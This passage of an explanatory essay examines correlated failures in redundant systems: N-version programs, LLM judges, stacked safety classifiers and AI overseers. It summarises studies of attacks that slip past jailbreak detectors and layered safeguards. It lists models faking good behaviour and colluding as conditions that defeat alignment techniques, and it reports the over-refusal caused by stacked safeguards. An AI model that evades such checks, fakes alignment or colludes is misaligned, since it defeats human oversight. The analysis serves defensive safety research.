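Even with c at 10,000, the method needs less than a hundredth of the data that a direct test needs. But it requires an upper limit on c, and testing the subsystems separately doesn't provide one. To meet the target, each pair of subsystems may make the same mistake together at most once in six billion hours. Checking that directly would take 18 billion hours of driving, six times as long as the direct test that the method is supposed to replace.

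The value of c can easily reach the thousands. Suppose two sensors fail only in the one hour in 10,000 with the worst weather, and each then has a 10% chance of failing. Each fails once in 100,000 hours overall. They fail together once in a million hours, compared with once in ten billion if their failures were independent, so c is 10,000.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use physics to argue for a low c. Radar copes with bad weather, but metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, both work less well in fog, rain and snow. But the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, and the vote counts these two types of mistake separately. They also argue that in heavy fog the lidar's warnings would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary stop would do little harm.

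This is better evidence than anyone has for two programs written to one specification. Butler and Finelli accept independence for physical faults in well-separated hardware. They object to formulas that calculate the rate of joint failure from more easily measured quantities, because nobody can test such a formula at the failure rates where engineers want to use it. Their objection applies to c, which is one of these more easily measured quantities. The physics also covers only part of the system. Software has to interpret each sensor's data, and if engineers train all three subsystems on examples that contain no overturned lorries, all three may fail to recognise one.

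Faulty processing can also undo the benefit of redundancy elsewhere in a system. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering out false spikes in sensor readings. The software had no diverse backup.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, calls this *low probability estimation*. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on three very small language models. The rare event was a model choosing one particular token as its next word. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on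 about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, usually too few to see the event even once.

One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If the alteration makes an input a thousand times as common, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. This works only if some of the sampled inputs cause failures.

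The other approach doesn't need to find any inputs that produce the token. It records the model's internal numbers just before the output on each of the 65,536 runs, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across runs. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Getting billions of records from thousands of runs again relies on an unverified assumption of independence, since uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

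Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see promise in the second approach, because for some events a search can't find the inputs that cause them. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a good scrambling function produce one chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated zero. The recombination method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the method's assumption of independence. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, but engineers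 testing a real system wouldn't have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones, much as the face-detection cascade does. It starts with a set of internal records, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes new variations of them, and repeats until some produce it. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. These estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method scored better on two of the three models and about the same on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method scored better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also makes a simplifying assumption about independence among the internal numbers, and Parulekar and Liu trace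 some of its worst underestimates to the distribution it fits to those numbers.

Estimating a joint failure rate for A and B would be much harder than estimating the failure rates in these experiments. The researchers drew each input token separately from a known distribution, but the distribution of real inputs is unknown, and patterns in those inputs can determine the joint failure rate. If two models both fail only on letters that are smudged, foreign and torn, their joint failure rate depends on how often those three features occur together in the post, which analyzing the models' internal numbers can't reveal.

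The methods also need an automatic way to recognise the event. A program can easily check whether a model chose a certain token, but to check whether a reader got a postcode wrong, it needs the correct postcode. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could judge more complicated outputs, for example by checking code for bugs. The estimate would then be the probability that the judge flags a bug, and it would leave out every failure that the judge misses.

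## What experiments show about shared failures

Testing can't show that two extremely reliable models fail independently, because their failures are too rare to count. When failures are more common, researchers can run many programs or models on the same inputs and measure how often several fail on the same one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program takes radar data and checks 15 conditions, several involving awkward geometry, to determine whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter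 the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the number expected if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Their team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

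In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They kept the original specification, the 200 entry tests and the million main tests. They made 69 attempts at the program, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. They then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three.

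| | Single versions | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| **Number tested** | 48 | 17,296 |
| **Average failures per million inputs** | 387 | 131 |
| **Share with no failures** | 56% (27 versions) | 68% (11,844 groups) |
| **Most failures** | 10,469 | 419 |

There were 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. This ratio understates the overlap because one very poor version failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it make up about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Among versions written in the same language, coincident failures were between 17.5 times (Python) and 155 times (Pascal) as common as expected.

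Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes *through* all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 8, a version with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

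The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs because of this mistake. A majority vote of three versions gets those inputs wrong whenever at least two of them are among the 18, which is true of 31% of the groups. A single version has a 37.5% chance of being among the 18, so voting gave hardly any protection against the shared mistake. The mistake accounts for about 157 of the average single version's 387 failures and for nearly all of the average group's 131. Voting removed nearly all of the other 230 failures, most of which came from the single worst version, because other versions rarely shared them.

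Using different programming languages didn't prevent the circle mistake. The same 419 inputs caused coincident failures in Python, Rust and Pascal. Versions from different agent systems also often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Some of the other failures came from the specification, which left unclear which of two related angles a program should compare with a limit. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results with the specified comparison function, which ignores very small differences. Some versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro were counted as failures because they used a different angle from the reference program.

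### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification can't show how common such shared mistakes are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* examined programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A program or a vote counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

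Redundancy effectiveness, mentioned earlier, measures how much shared failures reduced the benefit of voting. It is the actual gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. Both gains are measured from the average reliability of the individual programs in the group.

| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliability, all groups** | 90% | 91% |
| **Effectiveness, all groups** | 0.43 | 0.44 |
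| **Effectiveness, one model** | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| **Effectiveness, one programming language** | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| **Effectiveness, one style of prompt** | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Single programs were right 88% of the time on average, and combining five of them gained only 3 points. If their failures had been independent, the gain would have been around 7 points. Mixing models mattered far more than mixing languages or prompts. Asking one model to be unconventional, one of the three prompt styles, barely changed which tests its programs failed.

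Results varied widely between pairs of models. Groups that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest effectiveness, 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Groups of five programs from Ministral 3 and a small Qwen coding model did worse than their members did on average.

The average z, which measures how far the overlap exceeds chance, was 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size, and 2.04 on ordinary tests. Most of this difference can be explained by the number of tests. Each problem had about 21 edge cases and only 10 ordinary tests, and because z rises with the number of tests, that alone would raise it from 2.04 to about 3.0.

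The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that programs that fail different tests can contain the same mistake. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, but most of the programs relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of the layout. Counting shared failures on a set of tests can therefore miss a shared mistake.

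Products that companies develop separately may share fewer failures. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) cites studies that found very few common failures among off-the-shelf database and web servers. The survey also describes a system that ran several antivirus programs in parallel. It detected 98% of 7,220 pieces of malware and did better than a single antivirus program in 35% of cases.

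### Image classifiers

Learned models showed the same pattern before researchers began comparing language models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that many teams had built for the ImageNet photograph collection, and found that the classifiers' predictions agreed much more often than expected from their accuracy alone.

Meding and colleagues partly explained shared failures in *Trivial or Impossible* (2022). Nearly all the classifiers they tested got the same 46% of the ImageNet test pictures right and another 11.5% wrong, so two models could differ much only on the remaining 42.5%. If a first model fails on 25% of the pictures, including the 11.5% that almost no model gets right, a second model from the same pool can correct at most about half of the first model's failures.

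Training a model in a very different way can still change where it fails. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared classifiers that differed in settings, architecture, training method and training data (*No One Representation to Rule Them All*, 2022). The more two models' training differed, the less correlated their errors were. Combining two very different models, each right on about 76.5% of ImageNet pictures, gave 83.4% accuracy. Abe and colleagues found only slight gains from mixed groups of networks, possibly because the networks' training data differed less.

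### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparisons of language models use multiple-choice tests, because public leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question. Kim and colleagues used answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer much more often than random choice would produce.

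They then looked at which pairs of models agreed most. The next table is calculated from their statistical model for pairs from different companies. "More accurate" means each model's accuracy is one standard deviation above average.

| | Average pair | More accurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wrong answer, HELM** | 60% | 74% |
| **Same wrong answer, Hugging Face** | 40% | 45% |

Having the same developer added 2 points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, so on HELM the models' accuracy mattered more than their developer. Models from different developers sometimes still made the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly stated any connection between the two.

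Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared a sample of these ratings with the researchers' own. More accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors. This is useful confirmation because the models weren't picking from a short list of options.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA, their measure of how alike two models' answers are after correcting for accuracy, was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and it also seemed to hold for a few models with an unusual architecture,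 Mamba.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this trend. They make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve, and when the key is wrong, two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

Models that are only guessing can also give the same answer because they prefer the same letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for particular letters, and it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain why the best models agree on wrong answers.

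### Whether newer models share more errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the trend on much newer models. They had language models judge which of two answers to a request was better, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the reference choice. One group of judges contained GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and another contained five small models that anyone can download. The last two rows of the table follow approximately from the averages above them.

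| 400 pairs of answers | Five small models | GPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| **Average accuracy** | 66% | 92% |
| **Average correlation between errors** | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| **Two judges both wrong** | 16% | 5% |
| **Second judge right when the first is wrong** | 53% | 40% |

The stronger judges' errors overlapped more, so a second strong judge corrected a smaller share of the first one's mistakes. But two strong judges were both wrong far less often than two weak ones, so the greater overlap isn't a reason to use weaker models.

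The correlation among strong judges barely changed after allowing for how many of the small models got each choice wrong, so their overlap was not just due to some choices being hard for everyone. Pairs of one strong and one small judge had a correlation of only 0.07, partly because two models with such different failure rates can't have a high correlation, as explained earlier.

On a second set of choices, about which of two answers was safer, the three strong judges were right only 71% of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.60. People can reasonably disagree about safety, so some of these shared "errors" may be cases where the judges agreed with each other but not with the labellers.

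The study of 224 contest problems found the opposite for programs, with stronger models' failures overlapping less with those of other models. Average z was 0.80 between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.40 between two of the weakest models. The researchers think strong models avoid the simple mistakes that weak models share. But z has the same weakness as the correlation, which is that it can't be high when a strong model is paired with a weak one. The study also left out the largest models. The 2026 work therefore confirms the trend for judgments between two answers but doesn't settle whether it holds for programs.

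Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting, but some of this overlap can occur without shared mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of 568 events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters both give an event its true probability of 70% and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the models had probably also seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

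### How often a second model succeeds

In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) counted how many of one model's failures a second model got right, which correlations don't directly show. They did this for two pairs of small models on 500 competition-style mathematics problems.

| | Two Qwen models | Qwen and Phi-4 |
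|---|---|---|
| **Solved by each model** | 65% and 65% | 66% and 67% |
| **Solved by at least one** | 74% | 74% |
| **Both fail** | 26% | 26% |
| **Both fail, if independent** | 12% | 11% |
| **Second model solves a problem the first failed** | 24% to 26% | 21% to 24% |

The ranges in the last row depend on which model comes first. The second model solved about a quarter of the first one's failures, compared with the 65% or so it would have solved if the failures were independent. Using models from different companies didn't help here, as the mixed pair did slightly worse than the two Qwen models.

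*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations, such as the interest on a deposit or the weight a puppy will reach. Several of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. The chatbots, all from around October 2025, were right on 45% to 63% of the tasks. Correlations between the chatbots' results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

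These correlations mean that second models differ widely in how often they succeed where the first model fails. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest correlation. Given their accuracy, ChatGPT-5 must have been right on about 25% of Gemini's failures, and at least one of the two was right on about 72% of tasks, compared with 63% for Gemini alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest correlation, and Claude was right on only about 12% of DeepSeek's failures.

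Herambourg and colleagues see the partial overlap as a reason to combine models. But the scoring was strict, and 35% of the errors involved rounding or precision. Gemini, for instance, gave a body mass index of 31.8 where the calculator displayed 31.9. Other tasks depended on which formula Omni had chosen. Omni calculated the puppy's expected adult weight by dividing its current weight by its age in weeks and multiplying by 52, and a model that used another rule of thumb was marked wrong. Chatbots that don't know the company's conventions will all fail such tasks, so adding more of them won't help. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, which a single chatbot with a calculator could largely avoid.

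### Several models or one better one

None of these results supports multiplying individual failure rates to estimate how often systems fail together. But on average, a vote among three agent-written programs failed only a third as often as a single program. An engineer also needs to know whether the effort would have been better put into one model.

In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton accepted that Knight and Leveson's programs did not fail independently, but used their data to argue that three versions with a vote were still much more reliable, on average, than one. Hatton doubted that any known way of improving a single program would reduce failures by as much, even if a team spent the budget for all three versions on it.

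With AI models, the comparison often gives the opposite result, because a clearly better model may already exist. The table gives the best available comparison from each study.

| | Several models | One better model |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile program** (Ron and colleagues) | 131 failures per million, average vote of three | No failures, any version by the Codex agent |
| **Contest problems** | 97%, votes combining the two strongest models | 98%, GPT-OSS alone |
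| **Choosing the better answer** (Hossain and colleagues) | 93.3%, vote of GPT, Claude and Grok | 91% to 93%, each alone |
| **Colombian law** (Manrique and colleagues) | 84.3%, vote of 15 | 90.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| **Competition mathematics** (Liu and colleagues) | 74%, always picking the right one of two small models | At least 84%, larger models on similar problems |
| **Photographs** (Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues) | 83.4%, two models combined | About 90%, best single models by 2022 |

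The 84% figure comes from the earlier jury experiment, in which four larger models all gave the right answer to about that share of problems, so each must have solved at least as many by itself. The vote of GPT, Claude and Grok is the only case in the table where several models did better than the best single judge, and the margin is no more than a few choices out of 400. Adding eight other judges to those three reduced the vote's accuracy to 91.5%.

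The comparison is a little unfair to the groups, because the better model is easy to identify once the results are known. All 48 versions of the missile program passed the 200 entry tests. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing them, so nobody could have used those tests to tell the faulty versions from the good ones. A vote among three versions is a real improvement over picking one at random.

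Better testing would have removed that uncertainty. About 11,000 random inputs would expose the circle mistake with 99% probability, if someone knew the correct outputs. A second version is useful for testing even if only one goes into service. Engineers can run both programs on many inputs without knowing any correct outputs, and have a person look only at the inputs on which they disagree. A version with the circle mistake and one without it would disagree on all 419 inputs. Two versions with the same mistake would never reveal it, so the second one should come from a different model.

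Using several models helps most when they are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best. Kotte's two different taggers together avoided more errors on voice requests than either alone. When models err in the same direction, adding more of them helps very little. In three of the four comparisons in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, averaging the estimates of 14 or 15 models reduced their typical bias by 4% or less. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have cut it to about a quarter of its original size.

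A better single model can also be paired with a second model. The results for judges suggest that the second model will correct a smaller share of the remaining failures, because strong models have more of their errors in common.

### Pairs that nobody trained to differ

Most of the models in these experiments had no training on each other's failures. Baudry and Monperrus distinguish *random* diversity, which arises when separate teams do their work, from *enforced* diversity, where someone deliberately makes the versions different. The experiments on programs, leaderboards and judges nearly all measure the random kind. They show what an engineer can expect from pairing existing models, and a second model trained on A's failures could do better. The jointly trained Sudoku adapters described earlier specialised, but the share of puzzles that none of them solved fell by only about a quarter.

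Two of the studies used one model to teach another. Goel and colleagues used small models to label training examples for larger ones, testing 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained more on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike. Differences in accuracy explained much of that relationship, but not all of it. The small models answered some questions correctly that the larger models got wrong after training on the true answers. When trained on the small models' labels instead, the larger models got 42% of those questions right. Training can therefore transfer some of a second model's knowledge to the first, so that only one model has to be run.

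Liu and colleagues trained two small models side by side on mathematics. Each model also trained on the other's correct solution to a problem, but only when all of its own attempts had failed. This happened on about 3% of a sample of 256 problems. Ordinary training improved the two models' accuracy by 16.9% and 21.5%, and sharing solutions raised those gains to 17.9% and 25.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

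Fine-tuning each model afterwards on all of the other's successful solutions worked much worse, leaving both 7 to 8 points below ordinary training. The two approaches differed in when the training happened as well as in which problems it used, so the comparison doesn't show how much concentrating on failures helped. The method also has a different aim from training a backup. Each model learns the solutions that only the other had, which should make both more accurate but may make their failures overlap more.

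## Changed inputs and deliberate attacks

Nearly all the experiments so far counted shared failures on a fixed set of inputs. The joint failure rate can rise when the inputs change, even if both models stay the same.

The two postcode readers each misread half the hard letters and one in a thousand easy ones. A wet winter might raise the share of hard letters from 1% to 10%.

| | 1% hard letters | 10% hard letters |
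|---|---|---|
| **One reader fails** | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| **Both readers fail** | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| **Second reader right when the first is wrong** | 58% | 51% |
| **Joint failures, compared with independence** | 70 times | 10 times |

Both readers are as good as before on each kind of letter, yet they fail together ten times as often. The ratio in the last row falls because each reader's own failure rate has risen so much. An office that tracked only this ratio would wrongly conclude that its readers had improved.

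A new kind of letter can do more damage, because A's new mistakes may have nothing to do with the old ones B trained on. Suppose a bank starts using glossy envelopes, and in the next 10,000 letters A makes its usual 200 mistakes plus 300 on the glossy ones. None of the mistakes B trained on involved glossy envelopes, and B reads only 30 of those 300 letters correctly. Its complementary rate falls from 55% to 28%, and joint failures rise from 90 to 360.

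### Detectors that trained on short prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured a change like this at Google DeepMind. They compared ways of detecting prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Some detectors were *probes*, small classifiers that read Gemini's hidden states as it processes a prompt. Others were language models instructed to classify the prompt. The probes in the table were trained without very long prompts.

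| Attacks missed | Short | Very long | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Averaging probe** | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| **Attention probe** | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| **Redesigned probe** | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The five perform similarly on short attacks. At most 10% of short attacks get past both the attention probe and Flash-Lite. On very long attacks, that figure is at least 43%, because their separate miss rates add up to 143%. With Flash in place of Flash-Lite, at most 6% of very long attacks get past both, but the results on short attacks don't show that Flash is the better partner for the probe.

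The averaging probe fails because a short harmful passage barely affects an average over a very long prompt. The redesigned probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. It handled long prompts without training on any, whereas adding them to the training data made training 22 times as expensive. But the engineers could fix the problem only because they expected long prompts.

### What an attacker changes

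Disguised attacks differ from long ones because somebody has designed them to get past a detector. Suppose two detectors both miss the same one in a million harmful prompts. People who aren't trying to fool the detectors will rarely write one of these. An attacker who can automatically submit a million random harmful prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a search guided by near misses needs far fewer attempts. The attacker can then keep reusing that prompt. So against an attacker, how often both models fail by chance matters much less than whether inputs exist that both models get wrong and how much work it takes to find one.

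Inputs designed to fool one model often fool others too, since models tend to rely on similar cues. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier research on groups of classifiers, which found that an attacker who targets something the members share can defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one.

Classifiers that agree on ordinary inputs can still fail on deliberately altered ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) took unsafe examples that five leading safety classifiers had all flagged correctly and altered them to avoid detection. The altered examples got past two of the classifiers more than 60% of the time on average, and past a third classifier more than 90% of the time.

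### Seven safeguards attacked together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open language model, and ran an automated attacker that had information about which safeguards it faced. The attacker went through 100 harmful requests three times, trying to get answers. They point out that attacking two safeguards separately shows only whether the same *requests* get past both, since the attacker may have used a different prompt against each. In a working system, a single prompt has to get past every safeguard.

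One safeguard was far stronger than the other six, so the researchers also tested those six without it. The first row below is derived from the six safeguards' separate results.

| How to estimate what gets past six safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| **Multiply the six separate success rates** | 14% |
| **Count requests that got past all six separately** | 47% |
| **Attack all six together** | 57% |

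The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so the other five added some protection, but far less than multiplication predicts.

Luck probably explains part of the gap between 47% and 57%. The attacker searches at random and sometimes fails on a request that it could have got through. Counting only the requests that succeeded in six separate searches excludes any request that failed by chance in even one of them. Two of the filters blocked almost none of the attacker's prompts, yet only 65% of requests got past both in separate searches. When the attacker faced these two filters together, 72% got through, the same as for one of them alone.

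Much of the overlap between the six safeguards arose because some harmful requests are easier than others to get Vicuna to answer. Controlling for this removed 71% of the correlation between pairs of safeguards. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, it removed 34%.

The strong safeguard was a *guard model*, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers. It cut successful attacks from 74% to 3%. Adding the other six safeguards brought this to 2%, a difference well within chance. But all seven together refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 26 for the guard model alone and 8 for Vicuna without safeguards. For 23 of those 83 prompts, no safeguard caused a refusal on its own. Two of the safeguards change how Vicuna generates its answer, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

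One attacker got past the guard model only 3% of the time, but a second, which used a different method and a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 19% of the time. These exact figures won't carry over to current models, but engineers can use the same procedure on any stack.

### Classifiers around Claude and Gemini

Anthropic protects its Claude models with *constitutional classifiers*, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

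That version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. A prompt and its answer can each look harmless when read separately, so the second classifier did not help against attacks that exploited the separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three replacements by paying people to attack them. An attack counted as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons.

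| System | What the classifiers read | Serious attacks found | Queries refused in use | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two classifiers** | Prompt and answer separately | 13 in 695,000 tries | 0.073% | 100 |
| **One larger classifier** | Prompt and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| **Cheap classifier, then a better one** | Prompt and answer together | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
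| **Probe, then probe and classifier** | Hidden states, then the text as well | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is clear, but the counts of serious attacks are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system were no better than the one above it, testers would still have had about an even chance of finding at most one serious attack on it. Specialists outside the paid programme also found attacks on the third system that worked across the forbidden questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

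Cunningham and colleagues measured whether the probe and the classifier complement each other by comparing how the two scored recorded attacks. They did not count the attacks that both missed. The probe's ranking of the attacks matched the classifier's less closely than two classifiers' rankings matched each other. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores also let through fewer attacks than using either alone, which is better evidence because two detectors can rank attacks differently and still miss the same ones. The probe and the classifiers were trained on largely the same examples, but the probe takes Claude's hidden states as input and the classifier takes the text. The result therefore supports giving a second model a different kind of input.

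The final system is a cascade, so the classifier can only catch attacks in the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that the probe sends to it.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and the language model Flash decides doubtful ones. Letting Flash decide about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either alone, counting each false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten missed attacks. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. Their main results give the error of the pair but not how often the probe and Flash miss the same attack. They also write that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

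### Conditions that defeat several techniques

Engineers can attack a classifier and count what gets through. They can't do this for a future AI system that nobody has built, so any claim about shared failures there has to rest on argument. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai worked through seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
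- **AI feedback** replaces most of those ratings with an AI's.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker system's labels to train a stronger one.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the internal numbers linked to traits such as dishonesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
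- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

They then asked which of seven conditions would give each technique a real chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| **Developers won't accept the cost of safety** | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| **Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
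| **Models learn early on to fake good behaviour** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| **AI systems collude** | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| **Narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| **Judging work is no easier than doing it** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
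| **Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over** | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair because only the last condition threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

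All of this rests on judgement. Each entry means that failure is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is, and the conditions may not be equally likely. The table is also inconsistent with the text in places. For example, the table lists no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but the text describes both as risks. Changing those two entries would raise iterated amplification's number of weaknesses from two to four.

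Even a rough list of shared conditions is useful, because one of them can account for most of the total risk. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 10%. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher.

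### One AI guarding another

In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth (2022) objects to using one AI to keep another in check, comparing it to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. People want an AI overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so if the overseer fails, they have no other way to notice.

One commenter replied that if an AI called Bar checks for failures by another called Foo, the probability that the system fails is the probability that Foo fails multiplied by the probability that Bar misses the problem. Bar's job can be much narrower than Foo's, which should make Bar more reliable. Other replies pointed out that computers already routinely correct each other's errors, in everything from memory chips to data centres.

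Another commenter answered that these methods work because hardware faults are mostly random and independent. A checksum, a number that reveals accidental changes to data, doesn't protect against somebody who alters both the data and the checksum. An AI with bad aims would be more like that person than like a faulty disk. According to a further reply in the thread, the failures of many AI detectors used at once would be "extremely highly correlated", because a single change in how the watched AI thinks could defeat them all.

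The multiplication is correct if Bar's failure rate means its rate in the cases where Foo has failed, so the dispute is over how large that rate is. Suppose Foo fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a flaw that Bar shares and never catches. Bar catches 99% of the rest. Both then fail about 0.11% of the time. That is about eleven times the 0.01% given by applying Bar's 1% miss rate to all of Foo's failures, but only about a ninth of the failure rate without an overseer.

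Another commenter suggested allowing the overseer only to switch the other AI off. If it misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it, unless its presence has made them more reckless. Sizewell B's backup works the same way. Wentworth replied that the main objection is to plans whose *primary* protection is one AI saving people from another, and that extra safeguards help only if they can't raise the risk themselves.

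### Disagreement as a warning

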